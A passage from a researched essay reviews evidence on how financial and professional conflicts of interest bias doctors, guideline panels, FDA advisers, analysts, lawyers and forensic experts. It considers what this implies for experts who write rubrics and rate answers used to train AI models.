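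In the cruder comparison, paid oncologists appeared to prescribe the company's product less when it was one of the branded drugs, which is a reason to be cautious about that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues suspect this is because oncologists at large academic centres receive more payments, and the centres may also steer them towards cheap equivalents. The apparent effect disappeared in the comparison within doctors, although the interval is too wide to show much either way.

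This design cannot compare an oncologist with herself if she has only one patient in the data. At least half of the oncologists in the denosumab group had only one, so the result for that drug depends on at most half of the group. The method may also underestimate the influence of payments. If a company had won an oncologist over with dinners years earlier and she had preferred its drug ever since, the analysis would treat her preference as a fixed trait rather than an effect of the dinners.

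Comparing doctors with their own baselines also doesn't account for interests that change over time. An oncologist might read a promising trial, start using the drug and then agree to hear the company's talk. Economists have tried to address this problem by following physicians month by month. They found that spending on a cancer drug rose in the same month that the physician received a payment connected with it, and stayed higher for about ten months. The increase was about 4%. Sales representatives might still time some visits to coincide with a physician's new interest, but they would have to do so often and accurately to produce a rise in the same month.

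These studies make it likely that payments cause some extra prescribing, though much less than simple comparisons suggest. They cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the promotion that comes with it. A doctor who accepts lunch usually hears about the drug while eating, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that small payments may mostly be signs that a doctor has had such contact. A doctor at a sponsored meal about denosumab, for example, might learn that regulators have approved it broadly for solid tumours, but not that it has no established benefit at that stage of prostate cancer.

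Payments also seem to matter more when the guidance is vague. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the US oncology society warned against growth factors for low-risk patients in a prominent statement, and the difference within oncologists was close to zero for those drugs. It was largest for denosumab, where the advice was less direct. With only two drugs compared, this is suggestive at best. The multiple sclerosis study, as AJMC (2025) reports it, might fit the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 1.22 for moderately effective drugs and 1.07 for highly effective ones. Other influences on the choice may matter more when a drug is weaker, although the study did not assess whether the prescriptions were appropriate.

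### Conflicts among guideline authors

Writing a guideline is more like writing a rubric than prescribing is, because a guideline sets a standard for many doctors at once, while a prescription affects one patient. Guideline authors also have far more industry ties than doctors in general.

Denmark has unusually good records of doctors' ties to drug companies, because a doctor who wants to work for one must get permission from the health authority, which publishes the names. Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, checked this list for the doctors who wrote 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment. Of the 254 doctors, 135 (53%) had a tie to a drug company within the previous three years, compared with about 8.5% of all practising doctors in Denmark. In cardiology, 16 of the 22 authors had a tie. Forty-three of the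 45 guidelines (96%) had at least one author with a tie.

Bindslev and colleagues counted ties to any drug company, including companies with no product in the guideline, so these figures somewhat overstate the conflicts. But the Danish list leaves out travel expenses and fees for a single talk. Of the doctors with ties, 61% had substantial ones, as consultants, advisory board members or employees.

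Hardly any readers of the guidelines could have known this. Only one of the 45 guidelines included a statement of interests, and it covered three of that guideline's four authors. Only six of the 14 medical societies had a manual for guideline authors, and none of the manuals included a policy on conflicts. Many authors may have declared nothing because nobody asked, so concealment may not be the main reason for the missing statements. Expert raters could easily leave interests undeclared because nobody asks them either.

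Conflicts of interest are similarly common in other countries, but more of them are disclosed. In the United States, 86% of guideline authors for the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, had financial conflicts. In Canada, *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 guidelines that recommended specific drugs. In 15, at least one author declared a tie to the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended as a first choice. These 28 were probably among the more open guidelines, because the study had to exclude 40 others that contained neither disclosures nor an author to contact.

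Shnier and colleagues also compared the declarations of 48 people who had worked on more than one guideline, and found that 20 of them declared different interests in different documents. Some had probably taken on or ended contracts in between, and journals and societies ask for different information. But a single form is weak evidence that an expert has no conflict, because what she declares can depend on who is asking.

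### Whether conflicted panels recommend differently

There is much less evidence that these ties change recommendations. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, searched three decades of literature and found no study that had measured the effect, only case studies in which a recommendation suited its authors' financial interests.

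Two years later, the same group looked for a link between guideline authors' financial ties and the drugs their guidelines recommended. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) examined which blood sugar drugs were recommended in 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes. On average, 30% of a guideline's authors had a financial interest in the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended. However, drugs whose makers had ties to the authors were not significantly more likely to be recommended. Guidelines from the United States recommended more drugs than those from elsewhere, and guidelines with more authors recommended fewer.

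This null result offers little reassurance, because the researchers examined only thirteen guidelines and counted a drug as recommended if the guideline accepted it for any group of patients, even with heavy restrictions. That is a reasonable way to sort documents consistently, but it does not capture a preference between two accepted drugs. A panel that favoured drug A over drug B in every close case would still have been counted as recommending both.

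A systematic review published in 2020 combined the available guideline studies. It estimated that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely as those without to favour the product (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69; cited in Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*). The interval includes 1, which would mean that both groups were equally likely to favour it.

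If half of guidelines without conflicts recommended a certain drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63% of conflicted guidelines recommended it. The lower end of the interval would make that about 47%, and the upper end about 85%, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one. If conflicts made no difference, studies this size would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

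This does not prove that conflicts are harmless, and the 26% figure is not established. Lima and colleagues, who want guideline panels to manage conflicts, say the extent of the influence remains uncertain.

The question is hard to answer partly because conflicts are so common. In the Danish sample only two guidelines had no conflicted authors, so a researcher would have had almost nothing to compare the conflicted guidelines with. Reverse causation is again a problem, in a different form. If drug A works well, its maker has money to spend on consultants, experts want to study it, and an honest panel recommends it. Conflicts and favourable recommendations would then appear together because the drug was good. The within-doctor comparison is also hard to repeat for guidelines, since a panel rarely writes the same guideline twice while its members hold different contracts.

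### Specialty as an interest

A guideline panel could exclude everyone with a consulting contract and still consist entirely of people who earn their living from the treatment it reviews. In one survey in Norris and colleagues' 2011 review, 42% of guideline authors performed the procedure their guideline covered, and such procedures made up a third of their clinical work.

The review cited by Eccles and colleagues found that panel members tend to favour the procedures they perform. Breast cancer screening is a related example, because radiologists read the scans. Lima and colleagues describe a study of screening guidelines in which the odds of recommending routine screening were about six times higher when the panel included a radiologist, but the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to infinity. An infinite upper limit usually means that every panel in one group made the same recommendation, as would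 happen if every panel with a radiologist recommended screening. With so few guidelines, the estimate of six could be far too high, or including a radiologist could actually lower the odds.

The same study found a clearer link between the recommendation and the number of papers on breast cancer the lead author had recently published (p = 0.02). People who publish a lot on a disease may become attached to finding it early, or they may understand the evidence better than anyone else on the panel.

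Specialists can make the same reply about procedures. A surgeon who has done an operation hundreds of times knows which patients recover well, and a physician who has never done it may underrate it. This is a good reply, and counting recommendations cannot refute it, but patient outcomes could sometimes show who is right. If the extra patients whom specialists would treat do better with the procedure than without it, the specialists were right. If they do no better, the wider recommendation probably reflected bias. For many procedures, nobody has run a trial to find out.

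The expertise defence is much weaker for company payments. Bindslev and colleagues argue that sitting on a company's advisory board or giving talks for it serves no academic purpose, and that doctors can decline. This may be too sweeping, since some consultants learn about a drug's side effects before anyone else. But a cardiologist can know heart medicine thoroughly without a contract from a drug company.

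### What carries over to rating AI answers

The findings on small payments apply most directly to the experts who rate and train AI models. Most of the oncologists in the study by Mitchell and colleagues had received less in a year than a cardiologist can earn from Mercor in an hour or two. If ties that small can shift a choice of drug, a laboratory that asked only about large contracts would miss most of the relevant ties. A $25,000 threshold, like the one in the FDA's rule for clinical investigators, would catch a small fraction of them.

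In another survey in the 2011 review, 7% of guideline authors thought that their own industry relationships influenced their recommendations, while 19% thought that such relationships influenced their colleagues. At least some of them must have been wrong about themselves or their colleagues. Experts who rate AI models can probably also misjudge their own bias sincerely. The cardiologist in the two-drug example could tell a vendor in good faith that her consulting has no effect on her ratings, but she could be mistaken.

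The prescribing studies also concern choices between comparable drugs, as in the two-drug example. Rosuvastatin competes with other statins, and nab-paclitaxel treats breast and lung cancer about as well as paclitaxel does. A reviewer looking for medical errors would seldom object to whichever drug the doctor chose.

There is no good reason to expect the size of the effect to carry over from prescribing to rating, because the two differ in ways that could make it larger or smaller. If the difference for nab-paclitaxel did apply unchanged to the cardiologist, she would choose drug A about 17 more times in every 1,000 comparisons. With the figure for denosumab, it would be 74 more times.

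A company that keeps its drug's name in front of a doctor makes that drug easier to remember when she prescribes. This effect should largely disappear when she compares two finished AI answers, because both drugs' names are on the screen, but it would remain when she writes an example answer from scratch. If the company has instead persuaded her that its drug is better, she will bring that belief to both tasks.

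A prescriber's patients may come back with side effects or complain about the price, whereas a rater often sees only a few lines of text about a patient who may be fictional, and she never learns what happened next. This removes a check on her preference, but it may also remove some of the habits that lead a doctor to prescribe the same drug year after year. Raters may also judge thousands of such items, and nobody has shown whether this weakens or strengthens a slight preference.

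Companies' incentives also differ between prescribing and rating. The maker of drug A gains directly when a doctor prescribes it, so it has good reason to keep inviting her. It would normally have no way to learn how she rated two anonymous answers, so it could not reward her for her ratings. Any influence on those ratings would be a by-product of payments the company made for other reasons, at least until companies take an interest in who trains the models.

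Writing a rubric is more like writing a guideline than prescribing a drug, and the evidence that payments have an effect is weakest for guidelines. But guideline panels have a safeguard that many rubrics lack, because they have several authors who can argue with one another before publication. The Danish guidelines had a median of five authors. In PRBench, Scale AI's legal and financial test, one expert wrote each rubric and a second reviewed and edited it.

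## Expert panels, lawyers and financial professionals

Debate among a panel's members is a weak safeguard if most of them share an interest, or if the people who would have objected are not on the panel. A panel is captured when it is meant to judge independently but comes to serve the interests of those it judges. This can happen without bribery, through ordinary decisions about who sits on the panel, who pays its members, what they read and who stays after a disagreement.

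### How a panel is captured

The FDA, the US drug regulator, relies on about 30 advisory committees of outside experts. It normally asks the public for nominations, but the health secretary, the assistant secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress. A vendor's recruiters also choose experts, but less formally. When Mercor asks for lawyers from firms known for representing employers, it shapes the range of opinion before anyone has rated an answer. Referrals could narrow that range further, since people often recommend colleagues who think as they do.

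Panel members can have indirect ties to a company through organizations it funds. FDA drug committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom have consulting contracts. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined who funded the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11% of meetings, the donors included the maker of the drug under review. The study counted ties and did not test whether they affected votes. The researchers also point out that such ties belong in a section of the FDA's disclosure form headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. Similarly, a vendor that asked a cardiologist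 only about her personal income would not learn that she chairs a heart charity supported by the maker of drug A.

Impartial panel members can still hear one-sided evidence. Members of the public may speak at FDA meetings, and 43% of the speakers at 161 meetings reported a conflict of interest, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. A systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), puts the figure at 25% and reports that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. The laboratory or vendor chooses all the evidence an expert rater sees, which is the question, the model's answers and perhaps a reference document. If both answers recommend drug A, the rater cannot choose one that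 recommends drug B.

In the last step, the panel loses people who disagree. Companies that buy ratings often treat agreement as a sign of quality. OpenAI chose the contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Screening for agreement is a sensible way to find careless raters, but it can also remove careful raters who hold a minority view. Suppose ten cardiologists compare answers about drugs A and B, and seven always prefer A while three always prefer B. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, while each of the three agrees with only two, or 22%. A vendor that dropped everyone below 50% would keep only the seven who prefer A.

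### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Votes by FDA advisory committees are more like the ratings that train AI models than prescriptions are. Several experts answer the same question using the same evidence, and they declare their interests beforehand. The votes also matter, because the FDA followed them in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

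For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but the FDA seldom recused anyone. To analyze votes, the researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. They compared members with conflicts to members without them at the same meeting, so the drug's quality could not explain any difference in how the two groups voted.

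*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues: relative likelihood of voting for the drug (95% interval) | Pham-Kanter: odds ratio for voting with the sponsor |
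|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 1.49 if the member had no other ties (p = 0.03) |
| Competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | No detectable difference |
| Sponsor and competitors | Not reported separately | 1.16 (p = 0.48) |
| Advisory board, sponsor only | Not reported separately | 4.97 (p = 0.005) |

If members without ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise that to 69%, and one of 4.97 would raise it to 88%. The 4.97 estimate is very uncertain, because its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 15.

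In the earlier study, members tied to a competitor were, oddly, more likely to vote for the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out members with the strongest ties to sponsors, or that members with any industry tie may be friendlier to industry in general. The study had only 11 usable meetings for analyzing ties to the sponsor, too few to detect a moderate effect.

Pham-Kanter's result suggests that ties to several companies may balance one another. A cardiologist who advises the makers of both drug A and drug B has less reason to favour either, and losing one client would matter less to her. But although only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the p-values, treating the estimates as independent, suggests that a gap at least this large would occur more than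 a third of the time if there were no real difference. Even if the ties do balance, an adviser to both companies might still prefer either drug to a cheap generic or to no drug at all.

The advisory board result is stronger, though reverse causation could again explain part of it, since companies tend to invite scientists who already think well of their drugs. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* notes that two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned, found no significant link between financial ties and votes.

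Small biases matter most when a vote is close. Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest, and the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing two people from a 10–0 vote leaves 8–0, which counts as less favourable. No recount reversed the result. A recount would have changed the outcome of a 2005 meeting outside their sample, on three painkillers of the class that includes Vioxx. Members who had consulted for one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. That meeting is one striking case, and it came to attention because newspapers looked into it.

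Cooper and Riskind (2019) are more sceptical in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found that conflicts were consistently but weakly linked to votes for approval. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their conflicts did. After Congress made it harder for conflicted members to take part, the average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what the reform's supporters would have expected. A laboratory that dismissed every cardiologist with an industry tie might also lose those who know most about the two drugs.

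The FDA now recuses few people. GAO found that 496 invitations to 17 meetings about opioids between 2018 and 2025 led to 15 recusals and one waiver for a member with a financial conflict. An outsider cannot tell whether the low number of recusals reflects good recruitment or lenient screening. In 2019, the FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, and it had not replaced the guidance by March 2026.

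### The Lyme disease dispute

Connecticut's attorney general once investigated a medical guideline panel for nearly every step by which interested parties can take control of one. The panel wrote the 2006 guidelines on Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, for the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA). The guidelines recommended short courses of antibiotics and advised against long courses for people whose symptoms continued after treatment. Some doctors and patients believe the infection often persists and needs months of antibiotics. Insurers cited the guidelines when refusing to pay for this longer treatment.

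Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an antitrust investigation, and his office published the findings in *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008). According to Blumenthal, IDSA had not checked the panellists for conflicts before appointing them, and several had undisclosed interests in drug companies, diagnostic tests, patents or consulting for insurers. He also said that the chairman, who already doubted that chronic Lyme disease existed, picked a like-minded panel, and that IDSA told applicants with other views that the panel was full but later enlarged it. An earlier panel had removed a member who dissented. Blumenthal also objected that IDSA cited another society's guidelines as independent support, although the two panels shared several authors, including both chairmen.

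IDSA (2008) rejected these findings. It said the dissenter had left by choice and that the panel had considered all the evidence it received. It also argued that the panellists stood to gain nothing, because the guidelines recommended generic drugs and tests, and that they had turned down income for themselves and their colleagues by advising against long, expensive treatment. IDSA settled without a fine, and no court ruled on the facts.

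Under the settlement, a new panel reviewed the guidelines. A medical ethicist chosen by both sides screened its members for conflicts, and nobody from the 2006 panel could serve. The members took written submissions from about 150 people and organisations and held a public hearing. *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010) reports that the eight members upheld every recommendation, all unanimously except one that passed 7–1. They split evenly on whether to reword a summary statement about when a diagnosis needs laboratory tests. On the central question, they judged that controlled trials had shown little benefit from prolonged antibiotics and a considerable risk of harm, including life-threatening infections from the intravenous lines.

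Johnson and Stricker (2010), in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, argue that the review was not impartial. They disclose that they both belong to the minority side and testified to the review panel, and that Johnson helped develop the legal theory behind the investigation. A later guideline had a much broader panel. CLP, a laboratory trade magazine, reported that three societies led it and that patients and 12 more specialties took part. It also advised against more antibiotics for lingering, nonspecific symptoms.

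The review is good evidence that the 2006 recommendations were medically sound, but it did not settle whether IDSA had chosen its panel fairly, because a badly chosen panel can still give sound advice. An AI laboratory could copy the method by giving a disputed rubric to a second group of experts who have no conflicts of interest. This would work best where trials favour one answer, as they did for Lyme disease, and less well in the two-drug example.

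### Stock analysts and credit ratings

Biased experts are easier to study in finance than in medicine, because share prices and defaults later show who was right. In the 1990s, investment banks sold companies' new shares to the public and also employed analysts who told investors which shares to buy. A bank that wanted a company's business had a reason to want its analyst to rate the company's shares favorably.

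In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public. Some came from analysts at the bank that had sold the shares, and others from analysts elsewhere. The shares recommended by the bank's own analysts did worse, both before and after the recommendation. It is therefore unlikely that these analysts recommended the shares because they knew the company better, even though the bank had examined its finances before the sale. Sincere analysts could still have produced this result if companies chose a bank because its analyst already thought too highly of their shares.

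Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts at a company's underwriting banks gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their near-term earnings forecasts were not generally higher. The slant therefore appeared mainly in the judgements that were hardest to check. An earnings forecast can soon be compared with the company's published results, while a "buy" recommendation is hard to prove wrong.

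Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) examined 16,625 share and bond offerings and found no evidence that analysts' aggressive recommendations helped their bank win the business, after accounting for the bank's existing relationships and other influences. People can apparently favour an employer's interest even when the employer gains little from it. After the period studied, regulators made the largest banks separate research from investment banking.

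Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the borrowers instead. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a time borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during that period. After S&P began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating.

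Judgement also affected credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied how one leading agency rated 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided into slices of differing risk. The agency used a model to decide how large the safest slice could be, but it often allowed a larger one. The products with the biggest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

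A banker who grades AI answers about products his employer sells is in a position somewhat like the analyst's. He will probably mark a wrong interest calculation as wrong, because a second reader could check it. He has more freedom with a criterion such as "discusses suitable investments in a balanced way", and his employer's view of what is suitable may seem common sense to him. But his employer, like the maker of drug A, would not normally see his ratings, whereas an analyst's bank could read every recommendation and set the analyst's pay accordingly.

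An AI laboratory pays for ratings of its own model, much as a bond issuer pays for ratings of its own bonds. During training, the laboratory has good reason to want harsh ratings, because a model trained on flattering ones would learn less. When the ratings become a published score for comparison with rivals, its incentives are closer to the bond issuer's, because it benefits from a high score.

### Professional interest in law

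Lawyers have a professional interest in how people get legal help, even when they have no client in the matter. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, which usually includes advising people on their particular legal problems. The usual justification is that bad legal advice can lead to someone losing a home or a child. The rules also keep out cheaper competitors, and lawyers play a large part in writing and enforcing them. In a 1981 national survey of enforcement, the legal scholar Deborah Rhode found that only about 2% of the cases she could trace came from customers who complained of a specific injury.

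The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in 2015, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*. Most members of the state's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and others began to whiten teeth for less money, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the competitors, and sometimes their suppliers, to stop. It claimed the states' immunity from antitrust law. The Court ruled six to three that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

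The Court did not need to find that the dentists had acted in bad faith. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "dual allegiances are not always apparent to an actor." His remedy was supervision by someone outside the trade, rather than keeping dentists off dental boards. A laboratory could apply the same remedy to a rubric.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for grading a model's answers to a tenant who wants to recover a $900 deposit, and awards eight points for advising the tenant to consult a lawyer. At $300 an hour, three hours of a lawyer's help would cost as much as the deposit. Small claims courts exist largely so that people can handle such disputes without a lawyer. A model trained on many such rubrics might send people to lawyers when they only needed to know which form to file and by when.

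A criterion that favors telling users to consult a lawyer may protect them. A chatbot can invent a precedent or miss a fact that a tenant did not think to mention. A lawyer can ask questions, owes the client a duty of care and usually carries insurance. For someone facing eviction or a criminal charge, "consult a lawyer" may be the most useful sentence in the answer. The criterion also might have come from a laboratory worried about being sued, rather than from the lawyer on the panel.

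A trial would be the most direct way to tell whether the criterion protects users or serves lawyers' own interests. It would give some users a model trained with the criterion and others a model trained without it, then compare deadlines met, money recovered and fees paid. If the users whom the first model sent to lawyers ended up better off after fees, the criterion was protecting them. An easier approach would be to examine how the criterion's weight varies. A protective rubric should award more points as the stakes and complexity rise, and it should give equal credit for suggesting a free legal clinic or a court's help desk where these would serve as well. A rubric that awarded the same eight points everywhere, and only for a paid lawyer, would look more like a professional habit. A laboratory could also compare lawyers in private practice with salaried legal aid lawyers, who know the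 same law but have no fees to gain.

In England and Wales, people without a law degree may give many kinds of legal advice. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared lawyers with non-lawyers who did publicly funded legal work, and found that the non-lawyers generally worked to a higher standard. Specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. These findings are a reason to test the claim that only a lawyer can give adequate legal advice, though they are not evidence about the quality of a chatbot's advice.

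### Raters who may be training their replacements

Many expert raters know that the models they work on might take over part of their jobs, because the companies say so. InvestmentNews reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, described the company's work with simulated offices as removing an obstacle to "automating everything that people do." The economist Danielle Li argues that once a model has absorbed workers' expertise, that expertise effectively stops belonging to them, and they usually earn nothing more from it.

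It is hard to predict how this would affect ratings. A rater who fears for her profession might mark good answers harshly, reward referrals to human experts or leave the most useful parts of her knowledge out of a rubric. But she also needs the next assignment, which gives her a reason to please the client. She might also quit. In *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), the trade publication Human Resources Director describes Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor and found that they no longer needed her corrections after about a week. She decided that her work was making the model "more of a monster" and moved to a sales job. If the most worried experts leave, those who remain will be more comfortable with automation than their profession as a whole.

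Professional associations are more open about their stake. A resolution put to the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) called for model laws to stop AI from replacing doctors in prescribing or managing care. The AMA later announced a policy against licensing AI as a physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* In its August framework, it insists that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

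Around October 1, the association and five specialty societies issued a joint statement, which the American College of Physicians, one of the six, published as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The groups said that AI has tremendous potential, but they objected to claims that it is inherently better informed than doctors, saying that these "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, links the statement to a remark made a day earlier by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., that AI could give a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to sponsor the event where he said this.

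Both sides of that argument have something to gain. A September paper in the medical journal *JAMA* concluded that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, or doctors with AI, at the thinking parts of medicine. One of its two authors was Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI. The head of the American Medical Association replied that some of the studies behind the paper were simulations. His members' livelihoods are at stake, but his objection is fair and readers can check it.

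The associations' statements are evidence that doctors as a profession have a stake in how people use AI, but not that any doctor has graded an answer unfairly. Members may also not share their association's position. Littrell cites a 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 81% already used AI in their work and 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopted it. Doctors who sign up to train models may view AI even more favourably.

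## Controlled experiments on experts with something to gain

Records of real payments cannot fully rule out that a doctor who accepts a company's money already liked its drug, or that a company chose a bank because the bank's analyst already admired its shares. An experiment can, if the researchers assign the conflict of interest at random. If the experts who have the conflict then judge differently from those who don't, the conflict is the likely cause. Researchers have run such experiments with forensic psychologists and with students playing advisers. They have also sent trained visitors to working financial advisers, but there they controlled what the visitors said, not how the advisers were paid.

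### Forensic evaluators and the side that hired them

Some US states can keep sex offenders in custody after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both hire psychologists and psychiatrists to assess that risk, and the experts' ethical codes require them to be impartial whoever hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these experts were impartial.

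The researchers offered 118 experienced evaluators a two-day workshop on the standard risk assessments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In return, the evaluators agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, 108 of them did the work. Each met a real lawyer, and the researchers led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. The evaluators did not know that they were all scoring the same four files.

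Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues report that the largest gap between the two groups' averages, across four offenders and two instruments, was 0.85 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. With a gap that large, a prosecution expert picked at random would score the offender higher than a defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The typical gap was smaller, and some experts showed no bias at all. Comparing the two sides also cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

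The two instruments differ in how much they leave to the evaluator's judgment. The Static-99R mostly counts facts in the offender's record, such as age and earlier convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised has 20 items, many of them about traits such as lack of remorse, and the evaluator scores each 0, 1 or 2. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the more subjective instrument. This is to be expected, because evaluators can easily settle whether a conviction exists, but the same file might support a 1 or a 2 for lack of remorse. An evaluator who settles five doubtful items in her side's favour, by one point each, moves the total by five points out of 40 and can still defend every score.

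Of the known experiments, this one most closely resembles grading with a rubric. The evaluators were qualified professionals doing paid work, they used written material to judge people they had never met, and they filled in a standard form item by item. A cardiologist who grades a model's answer does much the same. The criterion "states the maximum daily dose" is like an item about past convictions, and "discusses the alternatives in a balanced way" is like an item about remorse. A laboratory could therefore expect less drift from narrow, factual criteria than from broad ones. Narrow criteria would help only with the grading, however, because an expert who writes the rubric also decides which facts earn points, and a structured form does not limit that choice.

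The evaluators' position was worse than the cardiologist's in one respect, because they knew which result their side would want, whereas the vendor that hires her has no obvious reason to want drug A to win. She is more like an evaluator who usually works for the prosecution and has taken a neutral assignment, which the experiment did not test. But the loyalty that Murrie and colleagues created was also very slight. It came from a meeting with a lawyer and a fee for reviewing files, without any promise of more money for a higher score. A consulting contract that has lasted several years could easily create stronger loyalty.

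### Financial advisers and undercover clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, studied financial advisers in their ordinary work by training people to visit them as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that suited the adviser's finances, such as chasing recent returns. Others, such as a set of index funds with very low fees, ran counter to the adviser's interests. An adviser who thought only of the client would correct the return-chasing and leave the good, low-fee portfolio alone.

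The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Self-interest explains this well, but the researchers did not vary the advisers' pay, and an adviser who sincerely believed in active management might have said the same things. The same problem arises with the fund manager who writes a rubric about retirement savings, since his honest opinions favor the products his employer sells.

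Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied Indian life insurance, a useful case because one product is plainly worse than another. A term policy pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while a whole life policy combines insurance with saving. The researchers calculate that a term policy plus an ordinary savings account can be worth more than six times as much to the customer as a whole life policy. Yet agents earn many times more from whole life, because its premiums are much higher and so is its commission rate. One bank's arrangement with the insurer MetLife capped first-year commission at 35% of the premium for whole life and 25% for term.

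The researchers began with 60 pilot visits in which the supposed customer described needs that a term policy would meet. Agents gave the right advice in 9% of those visits. In the later experiments, agents recommended the unsuitable, expensive products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on what the visitor said.

Commissions do not explain all of the bad advice. In one experiment, the researchers randomly varied both what the customer needed and which product the customer said they preferred, so the preference was sometimes mistaken. Agents responded to the stated preference as much as to the need, even when correcting the customer would have earned them a larger commission, apparently because contradicting customers makes a sale less likely. In the published version, Anagol and colleagues add a survey of agents, which suggests that some of the bad advice came from limited knowledge of the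 products. Agents gave better advice when customers said they had already spoken to another agent, and worse advice when customers seemed to know little.

These salespeople worked for a single insurer and earned nothing without a sale, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a cardiologist with a conflict of interest would choose the wrong answer. Their readiness to agree with a mistaken customer may apply better to AI raters, because raters who want the next project also have someone to please.

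### Bias after the incentive ends

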